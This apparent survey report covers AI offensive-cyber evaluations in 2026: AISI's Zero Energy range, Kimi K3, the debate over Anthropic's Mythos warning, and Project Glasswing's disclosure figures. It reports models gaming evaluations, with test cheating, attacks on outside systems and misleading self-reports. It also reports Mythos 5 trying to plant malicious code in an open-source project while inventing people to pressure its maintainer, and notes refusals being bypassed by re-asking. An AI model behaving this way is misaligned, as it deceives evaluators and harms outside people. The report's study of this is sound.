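Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, so a single trend line makes progress look more even than it is.

### A hardened network with no planted route

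AISI had warned in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It spent five months building a test called Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, helped review the design. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try.

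The simulated company has separate networks for its office, its system administrators and its research. According to Help Net Security, its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. The models started without a login and had to obtain the stored form of the research network's main administrator password.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it could finish. Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, never succeeded. These results are much stronger statistically than those on The Last Ones, because 12 successes in 12 attempts would be very unlikely if the true success rate were below about 74%.

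The newer Astra model was also faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI saw both models form hypotheses about the network, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Some conditions made the test easier for the models. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets from the rest of the system, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The configuration error let the models appear to be connecting from inside the network, so they could skip the outward-facing computers they were meant to break into first. The result is therefore evidence about what the models can do after an initial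 break-in, which is also the point at which The Last Ones begins.

The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most companies today, so it is hard to tell how well the result would apply to real networks. Those have defences that Zero Energy lacked, but they also have old software, careless users and forgotten accounts that an attacker can exploit.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes the Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but the evidence is indirect, since AISI tested Mythos Preview on easier ranges and has not reported any attempt by it on Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. The Astra models can be compared directly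 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that comparison shows a large improvement in one company's models over a few months.

The test's most important limitation may be that it had no security team. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading defences, so the difference between the two models could be smaller on a network with people monitoring it than it was in Zero Energy.

### Cheating, and attacks outside the test

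A model can also get a high score by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model examined tried to cheat in some cyber tests. Models searched the internet for answers, attacked computers outside the task, or probed the scoring software for the solution. Asking them afterwards was an unreliable check, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

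AISI's staff read the transcripts behind its published results to check that cheating hasn't inflated them, and they know of no case in which it has. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it depends on people recognising the cheating, which AISI expects to become harder as models improve.

In July 2026, a test led to attacks on real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking task, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten of these attempts, models took 19 actions against outside people or organisations. Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

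In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that some attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

AISI's own settings contributed to this behavior. In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, and nobody had told the models not to deceive outsiders. But some models behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI stopped allowing open internet access by default on cyber ranges and began introducing live monitoring. It later ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

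### CAISI and the Chinese model Kimi K3

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's best public model at the time. It cites CAISI and OpenAI for these scores.

Open-weight models have scored lower, but they are harder to control. Anyone can download their parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Users can then remove the safeguards and run the model where its developer can't monitor them, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

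In November 2025, Moonshot AI of Beijing released Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only modestly better at hacking than an earlier model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the British and American testers published a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

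Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills. But it never reached the benchmark's highest level, where a model runs its own code. The best closed models reached that level on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that an open-weight model can do so. No model had done this before Mythos Preview. The report doesn't establish how reliably Kimi K3 can repeat the attack, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

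The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. An attacker who can get only the public versions may therefore find a smaller difference between the models than the testers measured. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's parameters, so users no longer depend on Moonshot's service.

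### How much time withholding a model buys

Withholding a model gives defenders time only until attackers can get something similar elsewhere. AISI estimated this period by matching open-weight models with the older closed models that performed about as well. On AISI's puzzles, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On the ranges, it matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of almost seven months. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

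Kimi K3 fits this pattern on The Last Ones. It averaged 17 steps in July, close to the 16 managed by Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, announced in April, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI cautions against such forecasts because its estimate doesn't show whether open-weight developers can repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Kimi K3 completed no exploits on ExploitBench, which supports the caution. Exploits were the skill that most worried Anthropic, and open-weight models may take longer to catch up on them than on network attacks.

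Price also affects how many people can use these abilities. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token range attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker on The Last Ones, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. It occasionally refused, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

Anthropic's restriction may therefore have delayed attackers who needed an unrestricted model by several months. It delayed a rival developer much less. The delay for attackers who could use GPT-5.5 if they got around OpenAI's safeguards fell somewhere in between, depending on how well those safeguards worked.

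### What the cyber agencies warned

Official warnings became more urgent during 2026. In March, shortly before the Mythos announcement, the NCSC reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 per attempt. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models of the time had made almost no progress. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, add that the NCSC found the models' attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect, and that no public model had completed the simulation.

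In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away and called for a response from the whole of society (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). Models have not needed this specialisation, however. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, as Mosk notes, and both Astra models that solved Zero Energy are general-purpose.

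Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called December's Zero Energy results a significant step up. He also said they did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be better protected than many real ones, so companies had little reason to feel reassured that it was only a simulation.

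The NCSC told organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget. Haigh's advice, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, was mostly familiar: organisations should take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, disconnect old ones that nobody can patch or monitor, and practise responding to an attack. He also wanted them to find and deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

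## Was the Mythos warning marketing?

By the end of April 2026, AISI's tests had confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at attacking computer networks. The tests did not settle whether Anthropic had exaggerated the danger to promote itself, as several critics believed. The critics were right that Anthropic overstated its lead over other models, at least in finding flaws, but they had a weaker case against its claims about exploits.

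### The accusations

Outsiders had to take most of Anthropic's evidence on trust because nearly all the flaws were still secret and few people could use the model. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport pointed out that this made it hard to tell how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models.

Anthropic also seemed to profit from the warning. Two months later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the company's pattern "scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He recalled the hushed meetings in Washington and the rise in Anthropic's valuation. By then, the company was selling a Mythos-class model, with some guardrails added, to anyone who could pay.

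Sam Altman of OpenAI objected to the way Anthropic offered the model to a few large organisations. In April he compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then adding "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026).

*Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the rules written to suit oneself. Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, so his accusation was about the company's general habits, not Mythos.

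Some of these points are weaker than they look. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion by the day before the announcement, according to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, quoted in *Against Credulous AI Hype*. Investors therefore had good reason to value the company more highly even without the warning.

Anthropic gave away the $100 million in credit in its offer, though companies often use free credit to win customers. Altman had his own interest, because OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a competing model. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram recalls that the columnist Matt Levine once joked that Altman himself raised OpenAI's valuation by warning that its product would destroy humanity.

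Anthropic said in April that it would release such models once it had better safeguards, so the later release doesn't show that the warning was insincere. Inadequate safeguards would be a better reason to doubt its sincerity.

Marcus also made technical objections in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that Anthropic had made the test easier by switching off the sandbox, that open-weight models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He was right about the sandbox in the Firefox test. Newport also thought the progress was incremental, based on the CyberGym scores. But CyberGym doesn't test exploitation, where Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 was much larger.

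### The GPT-2 precedent

Marcus traces the routine to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, but declined to release the full version. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, co-wrote the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

OpenAI withheld the full model, its training data and its training code, and released a much smaller version with a technical paper. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse and spam. It said it wasn't sure the decision was right and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would give people time to discuss the implications. In the same post, OpenAI listed the model's record test scores and invited readers to apply for jobs.

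The complaints about GPT-2 were much like those of 2026. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* noted that other researchers could not fully verify the results. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern discussed the accusation that the company wanted hype, but also described being shocked by how well the model wrote.

OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 in May 2019 and shared the largest ones with selected partners. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, Grover, and also withheld its large versions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. By then, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms had not appeared and alternatives were available. The engineer Chip Huyen said at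 the time that the gradual release had not been very useful, because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a precedent.

With both GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, the developer praised and withheld the model in the same text, expected others to catch up, and was the only one to see the strongest evidence. But the evidence for Mythos Preview bore more directly on the danger. GPT-2's writing samples showed that it could produce plausible text, but whether this did any harm would depend on how propagandists and readers behaved. A maintainer who receives a report of a software flaw can check whether the flaw exists and whether an exploit for it works. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenBSD's developers had already fixed the 27-year-old flaw the model had found.

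People outside Anthropic had also noticed a change in AI-written bug reports. The Decoder quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, as saying that they had been obviously wrong or of poor quality until they suddenly improved. This supports Anthropic's view of the general trend, but it is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview itself because he was describing reports he received before the announcement.

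GPT-2's full release was a reasonable test of OpenAI's warning, and the predicted surge in abuse did not follow. Marcus made a similar argument about Mythos, noting two months after the announcement that the world had not ended. But Anthropic was restricting access during those months, so there would probably have been little harm whether or not it was right about the danger.

Jimmy Wales, who helped found Wikipedia, compared the Mythos warning to the alarm in 1995 over SATAN, a tool for finding weaknesses in networks. People likened its coming release to handing a gun to a 12-year-old, but no disaster followed. However, SATAN looked for weaknesses that experts already knew about, while Mythos Preview also found new ones.

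### Tests with cheaper models

AISLE, a security company, has run its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws since mid-2025. Within two days of the Mythos announcement, the company published an experiment with small, cheap models. Stanislav Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models he tried recognised the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

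Fort, who founded AISLE and is its chief scientist, gave the models only the function that contained the flaw, so they did not have to search for it. He told them that the function handled data arriving from the network and asked them to assess its security. In other tests he added hints about what to look for. The models could not run any code. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had found the flaw in FreeBSD's source code without being told where it was.

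A model that called every piece of code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the repaired function and found that it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version of the function and added the results to his article. The table also includes his grades for the models' analysis of the much subtler OpenBSD flaw.

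| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

The models raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is finding the needle in a haystack. If the models were wrong as often on ordinary code, scanning 10,000 safe functions would produce about 6,700 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since a function that has just had a flaw repaired looks more suspicious than most.

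Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper limit on what the models could do in a fully autonomous search. He argues that a well-designed system would narrow the search for them, as Anthropic's did by giving each copy of Mythos Preview a single file. This is a fair point, but Mythos Preview had ranked the files itself and could run the program to test suspected flaws.

AISLE later dealt with part of the objection. Its *System Over Model* describes a tool that scans an entire codebase without hand-picked extracts. The tool repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with a model as small as the smallest in Fort's experiment, and also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE already knew about the showcased flaw when it ran these tests, so the new flaws are better evidence that cheap models can make real discoveries.

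Neither experiment tested whether the models could write a working exploit. Fort told the models which protections FreeBSD lacked and asked how they would attack it. They gave plausible plans, but he did not test them. Mythos Preview's attack code had been too long to send at once, so it split the code over 15 requests. When Fort described this problem to the small models, none suggested splitting the code that way, though several proposed other solutions. Fort accepts that models like Mythos may have a real advantage in writing exploits, but considers exploits less important for defenders. Exploits still matter a great deal for judging the danger from attackers.

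AISLE has a commercial interest in the result. Its system works with models from different developers, so the company benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model. AISLE has also used its own FreeBSD discoveries to argue that defenders don't need expensive models. But Fort published the full transcripts and the unfavourable results on repaired code, so readers can check his conclusions.

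If Fort is right, attackers could already use cheap models to find flaws, so the danger was more widespread than Anthropic suggested and restricting Mythos Preview would do less to stop them. His results mainly weaken Anthropic's claim to be far ahead, which was also the claim most useful for selling the model.

### Share prices

On 27 March, the day after the leak, CrowdStrike's shares fell 5.9%, Palo Alto Networks' 6.4%, Zscaler's 5.9% and Tenable's 9.7%, according to Financial Express' *What is Anthropic Claude Mythos?*. Together the four security companies lost about $14.5 billion in market value. A fund that tracks the sector fell about 4% but had recovered by 3 April, according to TradingPedia's *UBS Flags Cybersecurity Pullback as Entry Point Despite AI Attack Fears* (2026).

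Security shares fell again after the April announcement, even though CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were partners in Project Glasswing. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* called this surprising. *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026) followed 13 security companies through the year. Their shares were down 19.8% by the end of March and 25.6% at their lowest point in April, so most of the decline came before the announcement. By 2 November they were 64.4% above their January level, while the S&P 500 had gained 10.0%.

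These price changes are not adjusted for movements in the wider market, as they would be in an event study. The closest event studies cover other AI news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that, around major model releases, the returns of the companies most and least sensitive to AI developments differ by about 3.5%. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) estimates an abnormal loss of 6.4% for eight providers of older business services over three days around an AI event in February. So a month before the leak, investors were already selling shares in companies that AI might displace.

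Share prices are a poor measure of danger. Security companies lose value if investors expect AI to replace their products, but gain value if investors expect more attacks to bring more customers. The bank UBS recommended buying security shares soon after the leak because it expected AI to increase demand for security. In September, *Callum Williams on cybersecurity prices* (Cowen, 2026) quoted Williams' observation that security shares had moved much more between 2020 and 2023 without anyone taking it as a sign of catastrophe. Cowen was more pessimistic than the prices implied.

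### Officials and regulators

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they included the chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs. Many were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting with Bessent and Powell on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

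Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic had not mentioned this condition in its launch post.

Other countries followed within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April. Four days later, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that Mythos could "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026). CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, at his request, to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries.

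On 15 May, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury said in a joint statement that current frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They told financial firms to repair flaws faster and to consider automated defences, but introduced no new requirements.

Ingram takes the American meeting as a sign that informed people believed in the danger. It does show that officials took Anthropic seriously, but the company had itself discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials beforehand, so the meeting isn't evidence that they had checked its claims. The meeting also brought the model to the attention of some of the world's largest banks, which is the sort of benefit the critics had in mind. The British authorities' statement is stronger evidence of the danger, because AISI had published its own tests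 by then.

### What a bluff would have cost

Anthropic stood to gain from the announcement whether or not its claims were accurate. Customers and investors would hear that it had the best model, and officials would want to talk to Anthropic. A company with a much weaker model could have expected the same benefits until somebody tested the model, so the announcement alone was weak evidence for the claims.

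A disclosure is more convincing if it includes something that a bluffing developer would avoid. A reader might think that Anthropic's claims are equally likely to be true or false, and that a bluffing developer would be only a fifth as likely as an honest one to allow outside tests. If Anthropic allows them, that reader should raise the probability that the claims are true from 50% to 83%, even before seeing the results. If both kinds of developer were equally likely to allow tests, the probability would stay at 50%.

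A developer loses many sales by withholding an excellent model but few by withholding a disappointing one, so the decision doesn't prove that the model is good. Once other evidence has shown that it is, the lost sales do suggest that the developer takes the danger seriously. Anthropic probably gave up some revenue, since demand for its models was growing fast. But it had also given cost as a reason for a slow release in the leaked draft, so it might have delayed most of those sales anyway.

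Outside testing was the strongest evidence in this case. Anthropic gave the model to AISI and to engineers at companies such as Google, which develops competing models. These testers could have exposed a large exaggeration within weeks. AISI's results supported the claims about attacking networks but did not cover the thousands of new flaws.

The partners' public praise is less useful as evidence because they had signed confidentiality agreements and some of them sell security products. CRN reported, for example, that Palo Alto Networks' chief executive wrote that Anthropic was helping to give defenders "the superior stack". Mosk later provided better evidence from the partners' own disclosures of flaws.

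In April, Anthropic published 15 hashes of documents that it promised to reveal later. Publishing them took almost no effort, and a developer that was bluffing would risk exposure only when the deadline for revealing the documents arrived. The hashes therefore gave readers little reason in April to believe Anthropic's claims.

Anthropic predicted that rivals would catch up in six to 18 months. Outsiders can check that prediction, and a company that only wanted to advertise would have little reason to say that its lead would be short. GPT-5.5 soon showed that the estimate was too long for network attacks, though not for exploits. Anthropic's central warning, that the consequences "could be severe", is much harder to test. It gave no date or measure of severity, so a year without severe consequences would not refute it.

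All of this can be true even if Anthropic had a commercial interest in the warning. Ingram similarly thinks that Anthropic may oversell its models and still be right about the danger. He adds that people who compare the company to the boy who cried wolf tend to forget that the wolf eventually came. The profit motive is a reason to ask for proof, which a company can still give by demonstrating what its model can do. The motive also helps explain which facts a company chooses to stress. Anthropic used its launch post to report the thousands of flaws Mythos had found, and its researchers mentioned the missing Firefox sandbox in a footnote.

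### Telling attackers what is possible

The more evidence a developer gives for its warning, the more it may help attackers. Anthropic revealed how it organised its search of OpenBSD and what the search cost. Fort considers the method very close to what AISLE and others had already built, so publishing it probably taught skilled attackers little.

Details of particular flaws are more useful to attackers. Fort's experiment was a weak test of whether small models could discover a flaw, but it is a good approximation of the position of an attacker who has read about one and knows where to look. After two follow-up prompts, Kimi K2 explained step by step how to trigger the OpenBSD flaw, though Fort did not test the steps. Anyone who had not installed the patch would be at risk from an attacker with similar help.

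Even the news that something is possible can encourage others to try it. OpenAI published GPT-2's results but not its training code, and other researchers built a comparable model within months.

Keeping quiet would also have been risky, because attackers were already using AI. In February 2026, Amazon announced that Russian hackers had used AI tools to breach more than 600 firewalls, according to Understanding AI. Many potential attackers had held back because skilled hackers were expensive and breaking into well-protected systems took a lot of tedious work. Models that can do this work cheaply put more organisations at risk, including some that weren't worth attacking before, and those organisations need time to prepare. Anthropic compromised by describing some repaired flaws in detail and keeping the unrepaired ones secret.

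## What Project Glasswing achieved

Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Its partners then disclosed and fixed far more flaws than before, though the model was only part of the reason. Open-source maintainers fixed flaws much more slowly than Anthropic found them.

### Firefox: 22 flaws, then 271

Early in 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's code for two weeks. The model went through nearly 6,000 files, and the team sent Mozilla 112 reports (Ben Asher, Lucas et al., *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, 2026). Twenty-two of them described vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025.

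Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in that trial, according to the announcement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* (PPC Land) reports that Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

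In May, Anthropic cited this more-than-tenfold increase as evidence of the new model's ability. High-severity flaws rose 13-fold, slightly more than the total, so trivial flaws did not inflate the second count.

The people and tools involved in the search changed along with the model. An outside team had found the 22 flaws, while the search that found the 271 was run by Mozilla's own engineers, who know the code, using software they had built around their existing testing tools. The software searched many parts of the browser at once and had the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw, which removed many false alarms before anyone had to read them. Mozilla had first built this system with Opus 4.6, and it credits its progress to better techniques as well as better models.

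The two figures also count different things. The 22 are entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue of disclosed flaws, while the 271 are individual bugs. Mozilla groups bugs reported by its own staff into shared CVE entries, so the list shows far fewer than 271 entries for Firefox 150.

Mozilla had already fixed the flaws that Opus 4.6 found, so those left for Mythos Preview were probably harder to find. To isolate the effect of the model, Mozilla would have had to run both models on the same version of Firefox, with the same software and the same budget.

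Some of the 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview found were 15 years old, and some could be used to escape the browser's sandbox. Mozilla said it had seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. The advance was therefore in speed and quantity. Mozilla fixed a total of 423 security bugs in its April releases, so more than a third came from sources other than Mythos Preview.

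### A comparison with firms that had no access

Mozilla is a single case, but Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, studied the launch partners as a group in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (November 2026). Mosk examined whether firms with access disclosed more flaws, how outside researchers responded, and whether attackers exploited the additional flaws.

Mosk collected 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. The main analysis covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. It compares 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners, Anthropic itself and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using any of its models. Mosk counted each firm's disclosures each month and estimated how much faster they grew at the Glasswing firms. This difference-in-differences method removes the effects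 of lasting differences between firms and of anything that affects them all equally in a given month. It assumes that without Glasswing, disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups.

On this estimate, access raised disclosures by about 120%, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month, compared with an earlier average of 29. The table shows Mosk's main results converted to percentages, with approximate 95% confidence intervals.

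| Comparison | Estimated change in disclosures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms | +119% | +46% to +228% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for access to Opus 4.6 | +63% | +3% to +158% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, until May 2026 | +40% | −5% to +107% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | −3% | −21% to +18% |

High-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Flaws that a crash can confirm rose about as much as those that can be confirmed only by understanding how the software should behave.

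The main reason to doubt the 120% figure is that Chinese firms could not use other American models either. The Glasswing firms had Opus 4.6 from February, and OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 in the month of the launch. When Mosk adjusted for Opus 4.6, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell by about half. That adjustment may go too far, because it attributes any rise in March to Opus 4.6, although the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview that month.

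The 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, are a closer match because they could buy the same public models. Compared with them, the estimated effect is 40%, and the interval includes zero. This figure could be too low. Some of the 26 may have been among the more than 40 unnamed organisations that Anthropic also gave access to in April. The comparison also has to end in May, because Anthropic then expanded the programme, so it misses the months when disclosures rose most. Oracle's disclosures, for example, rose from 28 flaws a month before the launch to 719 a month between June and September, but Mosk could not tell whether Oracle had access by then.

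Anthropic also chose the participants, which are much larger than most of the Chinese firms and disclose under different rules. China requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. If Chinese authorities had started holding back more flaws after April, the Glasswing firms would have seemed to improve by comparison. Mosk found no sign of this, since Chinese disclosures rose slightly. The test that pretended the launch happened in 2025 also showed no effect, which makes it less likely that the two groups were already diverging.

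Credits for individual flaws give more direct evidence. The Glasswing firms' own staff found about four published flaws per firm each month before the launch and 32 afterwards, which accounts for a third of the total rise. But flaws credited to outsiders also tripled, from 18 to 54, and most outsiders did not have the model. Some of the rise therefore had other causes, such as independent researchers using public AI tools more. The effect of access to Mythos Preview was probably substantial but smaller than 120%.

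Established outside researchers seem to have shifted from Glasswing firms' code to other companies' code. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who were finding flaws in 2024. Compared with researchers who had not worked on Glasswing firms' code, those who had worked only on it reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They remained just as active overall. If they moved because the firms were now finding the flaws themselves, companies without access also benefited from Glasswing. But part of the decline may have begun before the launch, and it was small in absolute terms. Even researchers who had worked mostly on Glasswing firms' code found only about one fewer flaw there every two years.

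### From suspected flaw to patch

Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45, on 22 May. Anthropic said that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those two categories, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

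Outsiders could not check the total, because most of the flaws were still secret. Writing in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it odd that so few of the flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'". Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms, compared with the 10,000 flaws that Anthropic reported after little more than a month. The partners may have had a large backlog, or many of the 10,000 may have been duplicates or less serious than the model rated them, but the public figures don't show which.

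Anthropic has published more about its own search of open-source software. The May figures for reports and patches come from a security mailing list message that quoted Anthropic's dashboard. The later figures come from Anthropic's 2 November update.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
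| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled over this period, from 6% to 12%. In May, Anthropic explained the low share by saying that most reports were recent, that maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and that the models were adding to the work of people who were already overworked. The first explanation was weaker by November.

In May, Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. That figure is probably too low, because an average over completed patches leaves out the flaws that take longest, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported.

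Companies fixed their own code faster. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mosk found no sign that the Glasswing firms had become slower at fixing flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outsiders' findings to vendors, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. This measure covers only flaws that the firms had fixed and disclosed, so it would not show a rise in unfixed ones.

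The number of open-source patches is disputed. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 patches, up from 421 in the figures VulnCheck examined in September. Anthropic should explain why the two counts differ, but the ledger's slow growth doesn't prove that patching had almost stopped.

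VulnCheck also traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, only about 0.5% of the year's total. That is a fair measure of Anthropic's own published discoveries, but not of Glasswing, because it leaves out most of what Mozilla, Microsoft and the other partners found in their own products. Epoch AI, a research group, found that June had more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity CVE entries as any month before the Mythos announcement.

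### What maintainers received

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program installed on more than 20 billion devices and systems. Anthropic had offered the project access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg never received it, but someone with access used the model to scan curl's code for him. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), he writes that the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, his team concluded that only one was a vulnerability, and that its severity was low. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

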